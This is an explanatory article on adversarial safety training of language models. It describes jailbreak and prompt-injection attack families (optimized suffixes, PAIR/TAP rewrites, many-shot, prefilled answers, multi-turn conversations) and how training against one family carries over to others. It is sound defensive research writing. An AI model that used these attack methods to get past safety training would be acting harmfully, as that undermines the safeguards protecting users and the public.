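# Attack-Family Overfitting and Forgetting in the Adversarial Safety Training of Language Models

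## What are adversarial safety training, attack-family overfitting and forgetting?

Adversarial safety training means training a language model to behave safely on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. Developers collect or generate attacks on a model, train it to respond safely to them, and hope that it will also resist attacks they did not use. Attack-family overfitting occurs when the model strongly resists the kinds of attack used in training but resists other kinds much less. Forgetting occurs when training against a newer kind of attack weakens the model's defense against an older kind. The distinction matters because more varied training attacks may fix overfitting without reducing forgetting.

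### Refusal training and the attacks on it

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This training does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. A judge model rated 68.6% of the base version's outputs harmful, compared with 0% of the chat version's.

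Developers usually combine two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference optimization makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate more highly. The part of this training that deals with harmful requests is called refusal training.

Safety training has a shallower effect than that zero suggests. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize." When Qi and colleagues began the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. They also compared the chat and base models token by token on harmful answers and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens. They attribute this to the training, which does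 little to change the model's behavior beyond those tokens. Human writers do not produce examples that begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom generates the harmful openings that reinforcement learning would penalize. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, divides prompt injection into a direct form, in which the user types the conflicting instructions, and an indirect form, in which they appear in a web page, email or file that the model reads while it works. A model facing a jailbreak should refuse or give a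 harmless answer, while a model facing an indirect injection should ignore the planted text and finish its original task. A defense may produce one of these responses but not the other, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the test measured.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that search for inputs in the same way. Five families appear repeatedly in work on jailbreaks, and some are also used for prompt injection.

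- Optimized suffixes add a string of tokens to the end of a request, and an algorithm picks those tokens to make an agreeable answer more likely; the best-known method, GCG, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).
- Rewrites by another model change the wording of the whole request: in PAIR an attacker model revises its prompt again and again in light of the target's replies, and TAP runs a similar search along many branches.
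- Many-shot prompts, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) studies, fill a long input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the target continues the pattern.
- Prefilled answers leave the request alone and supply the first words of the model's reply, which raised harmful outputs from near zero to over 50% in the tests by Qi and colleagues as the supplied text grew longer.
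- Human conversations over several turns spread the attack across a series of messages; *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) gathered 537 successful ones, at a time when researchers tested defenses mainly on single messages.

Researchers partly choose where to draw the boundaries between families, and the choice affects what they can claim from their results. In *COPA*, a study of prompt injection, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) train a model on nine variants from one benchmark and test it on six others from the same benchmark. They call this a test of generalization within a family, and they run separate tests with gradient-based attacks from outside it. A researcher who counted each variant as its own family could use the same data to make the much stronger claim of success on six held-out families.

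### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In the inner problem (the max), the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most. In the outer problem (the min), the trainer adjusts the parameters so that the loss is small even with that change. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two, searching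 for a bad input, updating the network on it, and searching again because the updated network has different weak points.

The protection this training gives depends on S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. If training makes the loss small for every change in S, then no attack within S fools the network. The objective does not cover attacks outside S, so a larger rotation of the image might still fool the network without counting against the method.

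Even inside S, the guarantee holds only if the trainer finds the worst input or something close to it, and no general method ensures this. Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence that their search came close. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the runs kept ending at similar losses. They acknowledged that isolated worse inputs might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on small color photographs.

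The version for language models has the same structure. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write it as follows, crediting the first such algorithm to HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of attacks and defenses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid \hat x^{*}) + \log\big(1-p_\theta(y \mid \hat x^{*})\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

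$$\text{where}\quad \hat x^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat x \in B(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat x)$$

In the second line, the attacker takes a harmful request x and a harmful answer y and searches a set B of possible prompts for the one most likely to draw out y. The first line trains the model on that prompt, raising the probability of a safe answer ỹ and lowering that of the harmful one. Its last term trains the model to give good answers y′ to harmless requests x′. Without a term like this, a model could do very well on the objective by refusing everything.

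The set B plays the role of S but is harder to define. For images, researchers can specify the allowed set first and then look for attacks within it. Text has no obvious equivalent. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker on a language model need not stay close to any original input and may send whatever text works. Nobody can search all possible text, so in practice, as Fu and Wang note, the attacks in use determine the search space. A developer who trains against suffixes has chosen a B that contains requests with suffixes. Driving the loss to zero on that set would completely solve the stated problem but would not guarantee any robustness to rewritten requests.

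Developers can respond by adding more attacks to training. Mądry and colleagues regarded training against several attackers as a more exhaustive approximation to the inner search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) identifies the same idea behind defenses that train on existing attacks, which are meant to protect against unseen attacks if the training is varied enough. Whether this works for language models is an empirical question, because the training objective does not guarantee it.

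### Static, regenerated and adaptive attacks

Compute limits how faithfully anyone can carry out the inner search. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG took 20 minutes on one data-center GPU to produce a single test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. Using a static attack set, a collection of inputs that does not change in response to the model, takes less compute. But training on a static set amounts to solving the inner problem only once, for a version of the model that changes within the first few updates.

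The alternative is to regenerate attacks during training. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 test cases and used GCG to update a few of them against the current model at each step, which avoids starting every search from scratch. This keeps the attacks current but does not add new kinds of attack, because every test case in the pool still comes from a suffix search.

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defense. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on detecting misuse, describes the adaptive attacker as knowing about the defense. Such an attacker can switch to a different attack family, so training on regenerated suffixes does not replace testing with adaptive attacks.

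The choice of attack can change a score greatly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), jailbreaks built from fixed templates succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with no added defense. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 94% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the corresponding figures were 62.6% and 100%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore looks much safer than Qwen3-8B when tested with templates, but nearly as vulnerable when tested with a trained attacker. The trained attackers presumably succeeded more often partly because their attacks were stronger in general and partly because they were better fitted to the target, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

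Static tests also stop being useful for ranking defenses once nearly every model passes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the July announcement that accompanied the paper by Wallace and colleagues, reported that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness evaluations.

Scores also differ in what they count. HarmBench's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a classifier finds that the model exhibited the harmful behavior. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count an item as a success if at least one of several attempts works. The second method gives a higher number for the same model whenever some attempts fail and others succeed.

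### Failures that look alike

Suppose a developer trains a model against several attacks in turn, and a rewrite attack then breaks it. Several things could have gone wrong.

The protection may never have extended to rewrites, which would be attack-family overfitting. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of this when training against suffixes brought smaller gains against dissimilar attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute a similar problem to the size of the available datasets, which lets models overfit to the attack patterns in them. To detect attack-family overfitting, a tester needs a held-out family, one not used in training, and can run the test as soon as training ends.

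A model has forgotten how to resist rewrites only if it once resisted them and no longer does. Showing this requires one test that finds high resistance and another, after further training, that finds it has dropped. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier attacks into new training. Replay can't help with a family that the model never learned to resist.

When another model generates the training attacks, the fault may lie on the attacking side. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. The defender then receives thousands of attacks that are all much the same. It may come to beat this attacker almost every time, and its high score will reflect the attacker's poverty of ideas. Loss of variety can bring about overfitting, and it can bring about forgetting if older strategies drop out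 of the stream, but it is a fact about the attacker and has to be measured there, by examining how diverse the attacks are. (Attacker and defender can also chase each other in cycles, with old attacks regaining their force.)

Models can become less safe even when their training data contains no attacks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that further training on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, six update steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. The effect of harmless data is harder to explain, and researchers have variously attributed it to training examples that resemble harmful ones, outliers, and data in the style of instructions.

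*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models refused less often after fine-tuning, but they retained information about which requests were harmful, since a linear classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activations.

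This complicates the study of forgetting. If a model's resistance to suffix attacks falls after a round of training against rewrite attacks, the content of that training may be the cause, or resistance might have fallen as much after the same number of updates on harmless data, such as recipes and homework help. A control run on harmless data would distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring resistance by round and family

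Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the usual way to record performance across tasks, again for image classifiers. A network learns tasks one after another. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on all the tasks and enters the scores in a table, R, where the entry in row i and column j is the score on task j after training on task i. For safety training, each task becomes an attack family and each score a defense success rate, which is one minus the attack success rate. Sood and colleagues apply the scheme this way to variants of prompt injection.

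The following table is an invented example, with three rounds of training against three families of jailbreak.

| | Suffixes | Rewrites | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (suffixes) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| After round 2 (rewrites) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After round 3 (many-shot) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows resistance to each attack family just after training against it. Entries below the diagonal show resistance to families the model was trained against earlier, and entries above it show resistance to families it has not yet been trained against.

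Backward transfer is the average change in resistance to earlier families between the time the model learned each one and the end of training. With T rounds,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

In the example, suffix resistance falls from 0.95 to 0.65, a change of −0.30, and rewrite resistance falls from 0.90 to 0.80, a change of −0.10. The average change is −0.20. This average excludes many-shot prompts because no training round followed theirs. A negative value indicates forgetting, while a positive value means that later training improved the older defenses.

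The first row shows overfitting to suffix attacks. After round 1, the model resists 95% of suffix attacks but 40% of rewrites, a gap of 0.55. This gap cannot come from forgetting, because the model had not yet trained against rewrites.

How much protection carried over also depends on where the model started. If it resisted 38% of rewrites before any of this training, training on suffixes did almost nothing for rewrites. If it resisted only 10%, a fair amount of protection carried over, although the gap is the same. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato account for the starting point with a companion measure, forward transfer, which subtracts a baseline score from the model's score on each task just before it trains on that task. Their baseline is a randomly initialized network. For a chatbot, the sensible baseline is the model before round 1.

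Their own results show how large forgetting can be. A plain network learned 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes it was −0.40, and average accuracy at the end was 0.43. The same kind of network reached 0.89 when trained on all the tasks shuffled together, so the low accuracy came from learning the tasks in sequence rather than from their difficulty.

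Backward transfer can make a bad defense look good, because a model that never learned to resist anything has nothing to forget and so scores about zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore use it to choose between models with similar average accuracy. Sood and colleagues also report average performance, which is the mean resistance to all families seen so far, calculated after each round and then averaged over the rounds. For the invented table, average performance is about 0.86. There is no good substitute for printing the whole table, because this figure looks respectable even though suffix resistance has dropped by 0.30.

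The entries also have to come from comparable attacks. If a team fills the first row using a static set of suffixes and the last row using suffixes newly optimized against the final model, resistance might appear to fall from 0.95 to 0.65 because the second test was harder, even if the model had forgotten nothing. Reusing the static set throughout removes that problem but can miss real losses, since a model may still resist the old suffixes but not new ones from the same family. It is better to rerun the attack against the model after every round with the same search budget.

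## How well does training against optimized suffixes protect against other attacks?

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains the first large test of this question. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods and compared 33 models. They also trained a model against only GCG suffixes, then tested it with the other attacks. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had reported negative results from training a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, which they used because running the attacks during training took too much compute.

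### How R2D2 trains a model

The method is called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It starts from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and uses the persistent pool of 180 test cases mentioned earlier. Each test case consists of a prompt x, which includes a suffix that the attack can change, and a target string t, the opening words of a compliant answer. One iteration has four steps:

1. The trainer draws eight test cases at random from the pool.
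2. GCG takes five optimization steps on each of them, editing the suffix to make t more likely under the current model.
3. The trainer computes three losses, two on the edited test cases and one on ordinary conversations.
4. The trainer updates the model once on the sum of the losses, and the edited test cases stay in the pool.

The full run has 500 updates. After every 50, the trainer resets a random 20% of the suffix pool, which keeps the suffixes from becoming too similar.

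If f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to the target string after the prompt, GCG tries to minimize −log f(t | x). The trainer minimizes a version of the objective given earlier for language models:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The away loss is 0.69 when the model gives the target string a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so it strongly penalizes a model that is likely to comply and barely penalizes one that isn't. The toward loss always uses the same refusal as its safe answer. L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations, and is used to train the base model to be a useful chatbot. Neither safety loss depends on what the model would write after the opening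 of a compliant answer. Both act on the early tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of ordinary safety training.

The run makes 4,000 test-case edits in all (eight in each of 500 iterations), so it edits each place in the pool about 22 times. At 20 minutes each, optimizing 4,000 suffixes from scratch would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. That is still a lot of compute for a small model, which is one reason researchers turned to perturbing internal activations instead of text.

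### Results on the 200 standard behaviors

HarmBench measures jailbreaks with 400 text behaviors. Of these, 200 are standard behaviors, which are self-contained harmful requests, 100 are contextual, meaning that the request refers to an accompanying passage, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Its classifier for the standard and contextual behaviors, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model, agrees with human labels about 93% of the time.

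Mazeika and colleagues compare their model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other researchers fine-tuned from the same base with very similar code. The attack success rates below are percentages of test cases, taken from the standard-behavior part of the full-results table, which combines the validation and test behaviors.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
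| Direct request | Nothing | 83.0 | 1.0 |
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts it into templates collected from the internet | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten templates with a genetic algorithm | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| Zero-shot | An attacker model writes a prompt once, without a search | 79.3 | 1.6 |
| Stochastic few-shot | An attacker model writes prompts, guided by the best earlier ones | 77.0 | 47.0 |
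| PAIR | An attacker model revises its prompt after each reply | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP | The same, along many branches | 83.0 | 76.5 |

The paper also gives GCG's success rate against R2D2 as 5.9% in the text, 5.5% in the table for all 400 behaviors, and 6.3% in the table for the test behaviors alone. These figures differ from the 0.0% above mainly because they include the contextual and copyright behaviors. The choice of split matters little for the standard behaviors. On the test portion, PAIR succeeds against R2D2 57.2% of the time and TAP 78.6%.

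The defense stops GCG completely, at least for this version of the attack and this search budget. It does little against PAIR and TAP. The 6.5-point drop for TAP could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about four points with 200 behaviors. Because of the weak results on PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot, Mazeika and colleagues suggested that trainers may need to use several diverse attacks.

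R2D2 also protects against AutoDAN and human jailbreaks, which lose around nine-tenths of their success even though neither searches for a suffix. R2D2 is therefore not a clean case of attack-family overfitting, and similarity to GCG's search method doesn't explain this protection. A better guess is that these attacks put the harmful request in a template that leaves it recognizable, while PAIR and TAP can disguise the request itself. But the zero-shot attack also lets a model write the whole prompt, and R2D2 resists it almost perfectly. The attacks that still work against R2D2 mostly combine rewriting with a search that keeps what succeeds.

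PAIR and TAP are not simply too strong for a model of this size. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained against several rounds of attacks written by people, holds PAIR to 7.5% and TAP to 5.5% on the same behaviors. It is much weaker than R2D2 against GCG, at 34.5%. (HarmBench replaces the closed models that PAIR and TAP originally used with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, which may make both attacks somewhat weaker.)

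Mazeika and colleagues rank R2D2 third-best among all models by average attack success rate, behind two versions of Llama 2. But seven of the 15 text attacks in that average optimize a suffix: GCG, two variants of it, and four older methods. On the standard behaviors, the mean success rate against R2D2 is about 0.1% for those seven and 36% for the other eight, a difference that is mostly lost in the average. A benchmark with fewer suffix attacks would have ranked R2D2 lower.

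On the contextual behaviors, the R2D2 model complied with 48% of direct requests, but with only 21% when GCG optimized a suffix against it and with none when the suffixes were optimized against other models. Optimization normally raises compliance, for example from 3% to 58% for Llama 2 7B Chat. A few other models also comply less often under GCG, but by 12 points at most, compared with 27 for R2D2. The rates don't show whether R2D2 refused or produced garbled text. Either way, it seems to have learned in part to react to the presence of a suffix, and its near-perfect GCG score overstates how readily it refuses harmful requests in general.

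### How much of the gain is learning to refuse?

Zephyr is a poor baseline for judging the broad gains. Its developers fine-tuned it for helpfulness and did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, so it complied with 83% of the standard requests when asked directly. The human templates did no better, at 83.4%, and PAIR did worse, at 70%. Since these attacks added nothing to a plain request on Zephyr, their failure against R2D2 may show only that R2D2 refuses plain requests, which it does 99% of the time.

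The two models also differ in that Zephyr went through a stage of preference optimization that R2D2 did not. Mazeika and colleagues point this out when comparing scores on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, where Zephyr scores 7.34 and R2D2 6.0. They prefer to compare R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct, which scores 6.5.

A proper control would start from the same base model and use the same conversations, the same 500 updates, and the same away and toward losses, but apply those losses to harmful requests with no suffix. Let A₀ be the success rate of some attack on a model trained only on the conversations, A₁ its rate on this control, and A₂ its rate on R2D2. Then

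$$A_0 - A_2 = (A_0 - A_1) + (A_1 - A_2)$$

The first bracket is the gain from learning to refuse at all, and the second is the gain from training against optimized suffixes. For human templates, the two gains total about 78 points if Zephyr is used in place of the missing A₀. HarmBench's results don't show how much each gain contributes to that total.

Another control worth training would use harmful requests followed by random, unoptimized suffixes, to separate the effect of the optimization from that of seeing odd text at the end of a prompt. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a related experiment with Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Training on random tokens improved their resistance to GCG, and it helped small models more than large ones. The paper suggests that small models rely on simple cues, so some examples with unexpected suffixes are enough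 to teach them something useful, while larger models need to train on more sophisticated attacks. R2D2's behavior on the contextual requests is consistent with reliance on a simple cue.

Models already in HarmBench can roughly substitute for the first control. One is Qwen 7B Chat, an early open model from Alibaba, which refuses 93% of direct standard requests. It had some safety training, but HarmBench doesn't mention any training against suffixes.

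| Attack success rate, standard behaviors (%) | Direct | GCG | Human jailbreaks | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0 | 79.5 | 28.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 34.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Qwen's refusals collapse under GCG, so ordinary refusal training cannot explain R2D2's score against that attack. R2D2 also does much better than Qwen against both kinds of template, which suggests that suffix training gave some protection against attacks outside its own family. The two models do equally well against PAIR, and Qwen does slightly better against TAP. In this comparison, suffix training gave R2D2 no more protection against rewrites than a model gets from learning to refuse. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in their base networks and training data, but Vicuna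 13B and Baichuan 2 13B, which also refuse most direct requests, have results much closer to Qwen's than to R2D2's.

Some protection may carry over to other attacks, because attacks that look very different have a similar effect inside the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They computed a direction in the model's internal activations, which they call the refusal feature, by subtracting the average activation on 500 harmless instructions from the average on 500 harmful ones. Successful attacks on three models by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates all moved the activations of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction, toward those of harmless requests. When they set the feature back to its usual value for harmful requests, the success rates of all four attacks fell sharply.

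If suffix training teaches a model to refuse even when this signal is weak, it should help against every attack that weakens the signal. That would explain R2D2's advantage over Qwen on templates, but R2D2 should then also have an advantage on PAIR, and the figures do not show one. A shared mechanism therefore makes broad protection possible, but training on one attack family may not produce it.

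### Longer suffixes and other suffix searches

Training against one kind of suffix may not protect against others, such as longer ones. Longer suffixes give the attacker more tokens to work with and take more compute to optimize during training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be defended against suffixes of length M by training on suffixes whose length grows only in proportion to √M. They support this with a theorem about a simplified model and experiments on real ones.

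The theorem concerns linear regression. A prompt contains N solved examples, each an input xᵢ of dimension d with its label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. After these come M further examples, and the attacker can shift each of their inputs by a distance of up to ε. The prompt ends with a new input, whose label the model must predict. The shifted examples play the part of suffix tokens, and the attacker chooses the shifts to make the squared error of the prediction as large as possible. For a model trained on suffixes of length M_train and attacked with suffixes of length M_test, Fu and colleagues prove that

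$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, through the ratio √M_test / M_train. If the attacker quadruples the suffix length, the trainer only needs to double the length of the training suffixes to keep this term unchanged.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

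- The model is a single layer of linear attention, much simpler than a real transformer, and starts from a particular, small initialization.
- The hidden weights and the inputs follow normal distributions, and the variance of the inputs is bounded.
- Training runs for an infinitely long time in infinitely small steps, and it minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.
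- Neither suffix is longer than a constant multiple of N, and ε grows in proportion to √d, to imitate the large but limited choice of tokens in a real vocabulary.

The result describes how an upper bound on the error scales, and the bound is loose. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an expected error of half the total variance of the inputs, whatever the attacker did. The bound in the underlying theorem is at least twice that variance, or four times this model's error, so it cannot show that a trained model performs well. It also doesn't show that training on short suffixes is as good as training on long ones. The last term of the bound shrinks as the suffixes get longer if M_train equals M_test, but stays constant under the square-root rule, so the case for short suffixes has to rest on the experiments.

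Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of a fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens. They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests, sampling ten answers to each attack. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful, which is a harsher standard than HarmBench's single answer.

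For GCG, the success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success of every suffix attack by at least 30% at every length. Training took about 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes. A further test on Vicuna 13B gave the clearest figures, shown here as the percentage of requests for which GCG succeeded.

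| Length of attack suffix (tokens) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Trained on 5-token suffixes | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| Trained on 20-token suffixes | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Training against five-token suffixes protects well against attacks of that length but not much against long ones. Training against 20-token suffixes protects at every length tested, including suffixes six times as long.

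In a crude check against these numbers, the square-root rule does better than the plain ratio of the two lengths, but it still overestimates the 7% success rate of the 120-token attack on the 20-token model. If protection depended on the plain ratio, that model should do about as badly as the 5-token model facing 30 tokens, which would put the rate somewhere between 30% and 53%. The square-root rule instead matches it to the 5-token model facing 7 or 8 tokens, which implies a rate between 11% and 19%. The bottom row does not rise with attack length at all, so the data fit equally well with a simple threshold in training length, somewhere between 5 and 20 tokens, beyond which attack length hardly matters. A correlation with the ratio cannot settle this, because the success rate would correlate with it even if only the training length mattered.

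Protection also extends to attackers who search for longer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, training against 64 steps of GCG made models of every size more resistant to attacks of 128 steps. Some of these models classified spam, so the result is not purely about jailbreaks.

Protection extends less evenly to other methods of finding a suffix. Fu and colleagues tested four besides GCG. After GCG training, two barely worked. One was AmpleGCG, in which a trained model generates the suffixes, and the other was a method by Zhu and colleagues called AutoDAN, which is unrelated to the template attack of the same name in HarmBench. The other two, BEAST and GCQ, search without using gradients from the target and remained more effective. On Llama 3 8B after training with 20-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on 1% to 8% of requests, depending on suffix length, and BEAST on 4% to 21%. In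 a separate experiment on two models, training on 30-token BEAST suffixes reduced the success rates of both BEAST and GCG from nearly 100% to around 20%. BEAST and GCG make the same kind of change to the prompt but search for it differently. Fu and colleagues treat BEAST as an unseen attack and suggest training on more than one attack.

### Suffix training and attacks without suffixes

The same experiments test protection against other kinds of attack better than R2D2 does, because Fu and colleagues compare each model before and after the training. They used two attacks that add no suffix, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception is a handwritten role-play template.

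| Attack success rate (%) by length of training suffix | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepInception on Vicuna 7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Qwen2.5, training with the shortest suffixes reduced DeepInception's success rate from 89% to zero. Suffix training thus almost eliminates this role-play attack, as it did the template attacks on R2D2. PAIR is again less affected, but its success rate falls by at least 45 points on Qwen2.5, compared with 12.5 points in HarmBench. The claim that suffix training does nothing against rewrites is therefore too strong, at least for models that could already refuse harmful requests.

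Lengthening the training suffixes from 5 to 20 tokens cut the success rate of long GCG suffixes on Vicuna 13B from about 70% to about 8%. It had no clear effect on PAIR, whose success rate dropped with five-token training suffixes and then varied by amounts that 100 requests cannot distinguish from noise. If resistance to suffixes were what protected the models from PAIR, more resistance should have lowered PAIR's success rate further. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms.

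A simpler possibility is that the models improved because they received 125 updates of training to refuse harmful requests, and that the suffixes didn't matter. The models may also have become more likely to refuse requests in general. Fu and colleagues found some loss of quality on ordinary instructions, although the models' answers still won close to half or more of their comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model. However, this measure was not designed to detect over-refusal. The table does not include a model that received the same training on harmful requests without suffixes. "None" means no adversarial training, so the largest drop in each PAIR row mixes the effect of the suffixes with that of the refusal training.

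## Does training on perturbed internal activations give broader protection?

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a few dozen layers. The values that each layer produces are the model's activations. Two jailbreaks with no words in common may still produce similar activations. If they do, a trainer can skip the search for attack text, push the activations directly toward those that jailbreaks produce, and train the model to refuse anyway. This might protect against attack families that nobody anticipated.

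Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose a related hypothesis in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They suggest that attacking a model's inner layers should help training remove the mechanisms behind a harmful behavior, because those layers represent features more abstractly than the input does. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations in roughly the same direction. An attack that changes activations differently could still succeed.

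### How the attacker perturbs a model from inside

Embedding-space adversarial training, also known as continuous adversarial training, perturbs the embeddings and leaves the text alone. Fu and Wang write it as follows, crediting a 2024 paper by Xhonneux and colleagues:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

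$$\text{where}\quad \delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

As before, x is a harmful request, y is a harmful answer, and ỹ is a safe answer, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ is a good answer to it. E(x) is the sequence of embeddings, δᵢ is the change to the embedding of token i, and α sets the weight of the safety term. The L2 bound keeps the length of each δᵢ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to at most ε.

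The attacker finds δ by projected gradient descent:

1. It computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each embedding would alter the probability of the harmful answer.
2. It takes a step in the direction that raises this probability fastest.
3. If any δᵢ is now longer than ε, it shrinks that δᵢ back to length ε.
4. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times, and the trainer then updates the model on the result.

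GCG can't follow the gradient in small steps, because no text lies halfway between two tokens, so it has to try many substitutions. Training in embedding space is much faster. Fu and Wang's embedding-space runs on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters took about 6 to 16 minutes, compared with 16 hours for R2D2.

The method is faster but less realistic, because most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text that a user could type. Rewritten requests also usually have a different number of tokens from the original, so they fall outside the set of perturbations allowed around it. Training on perturbed embeddings can therefore protect against rewrites only if the model responds similarly to both kinds of change.

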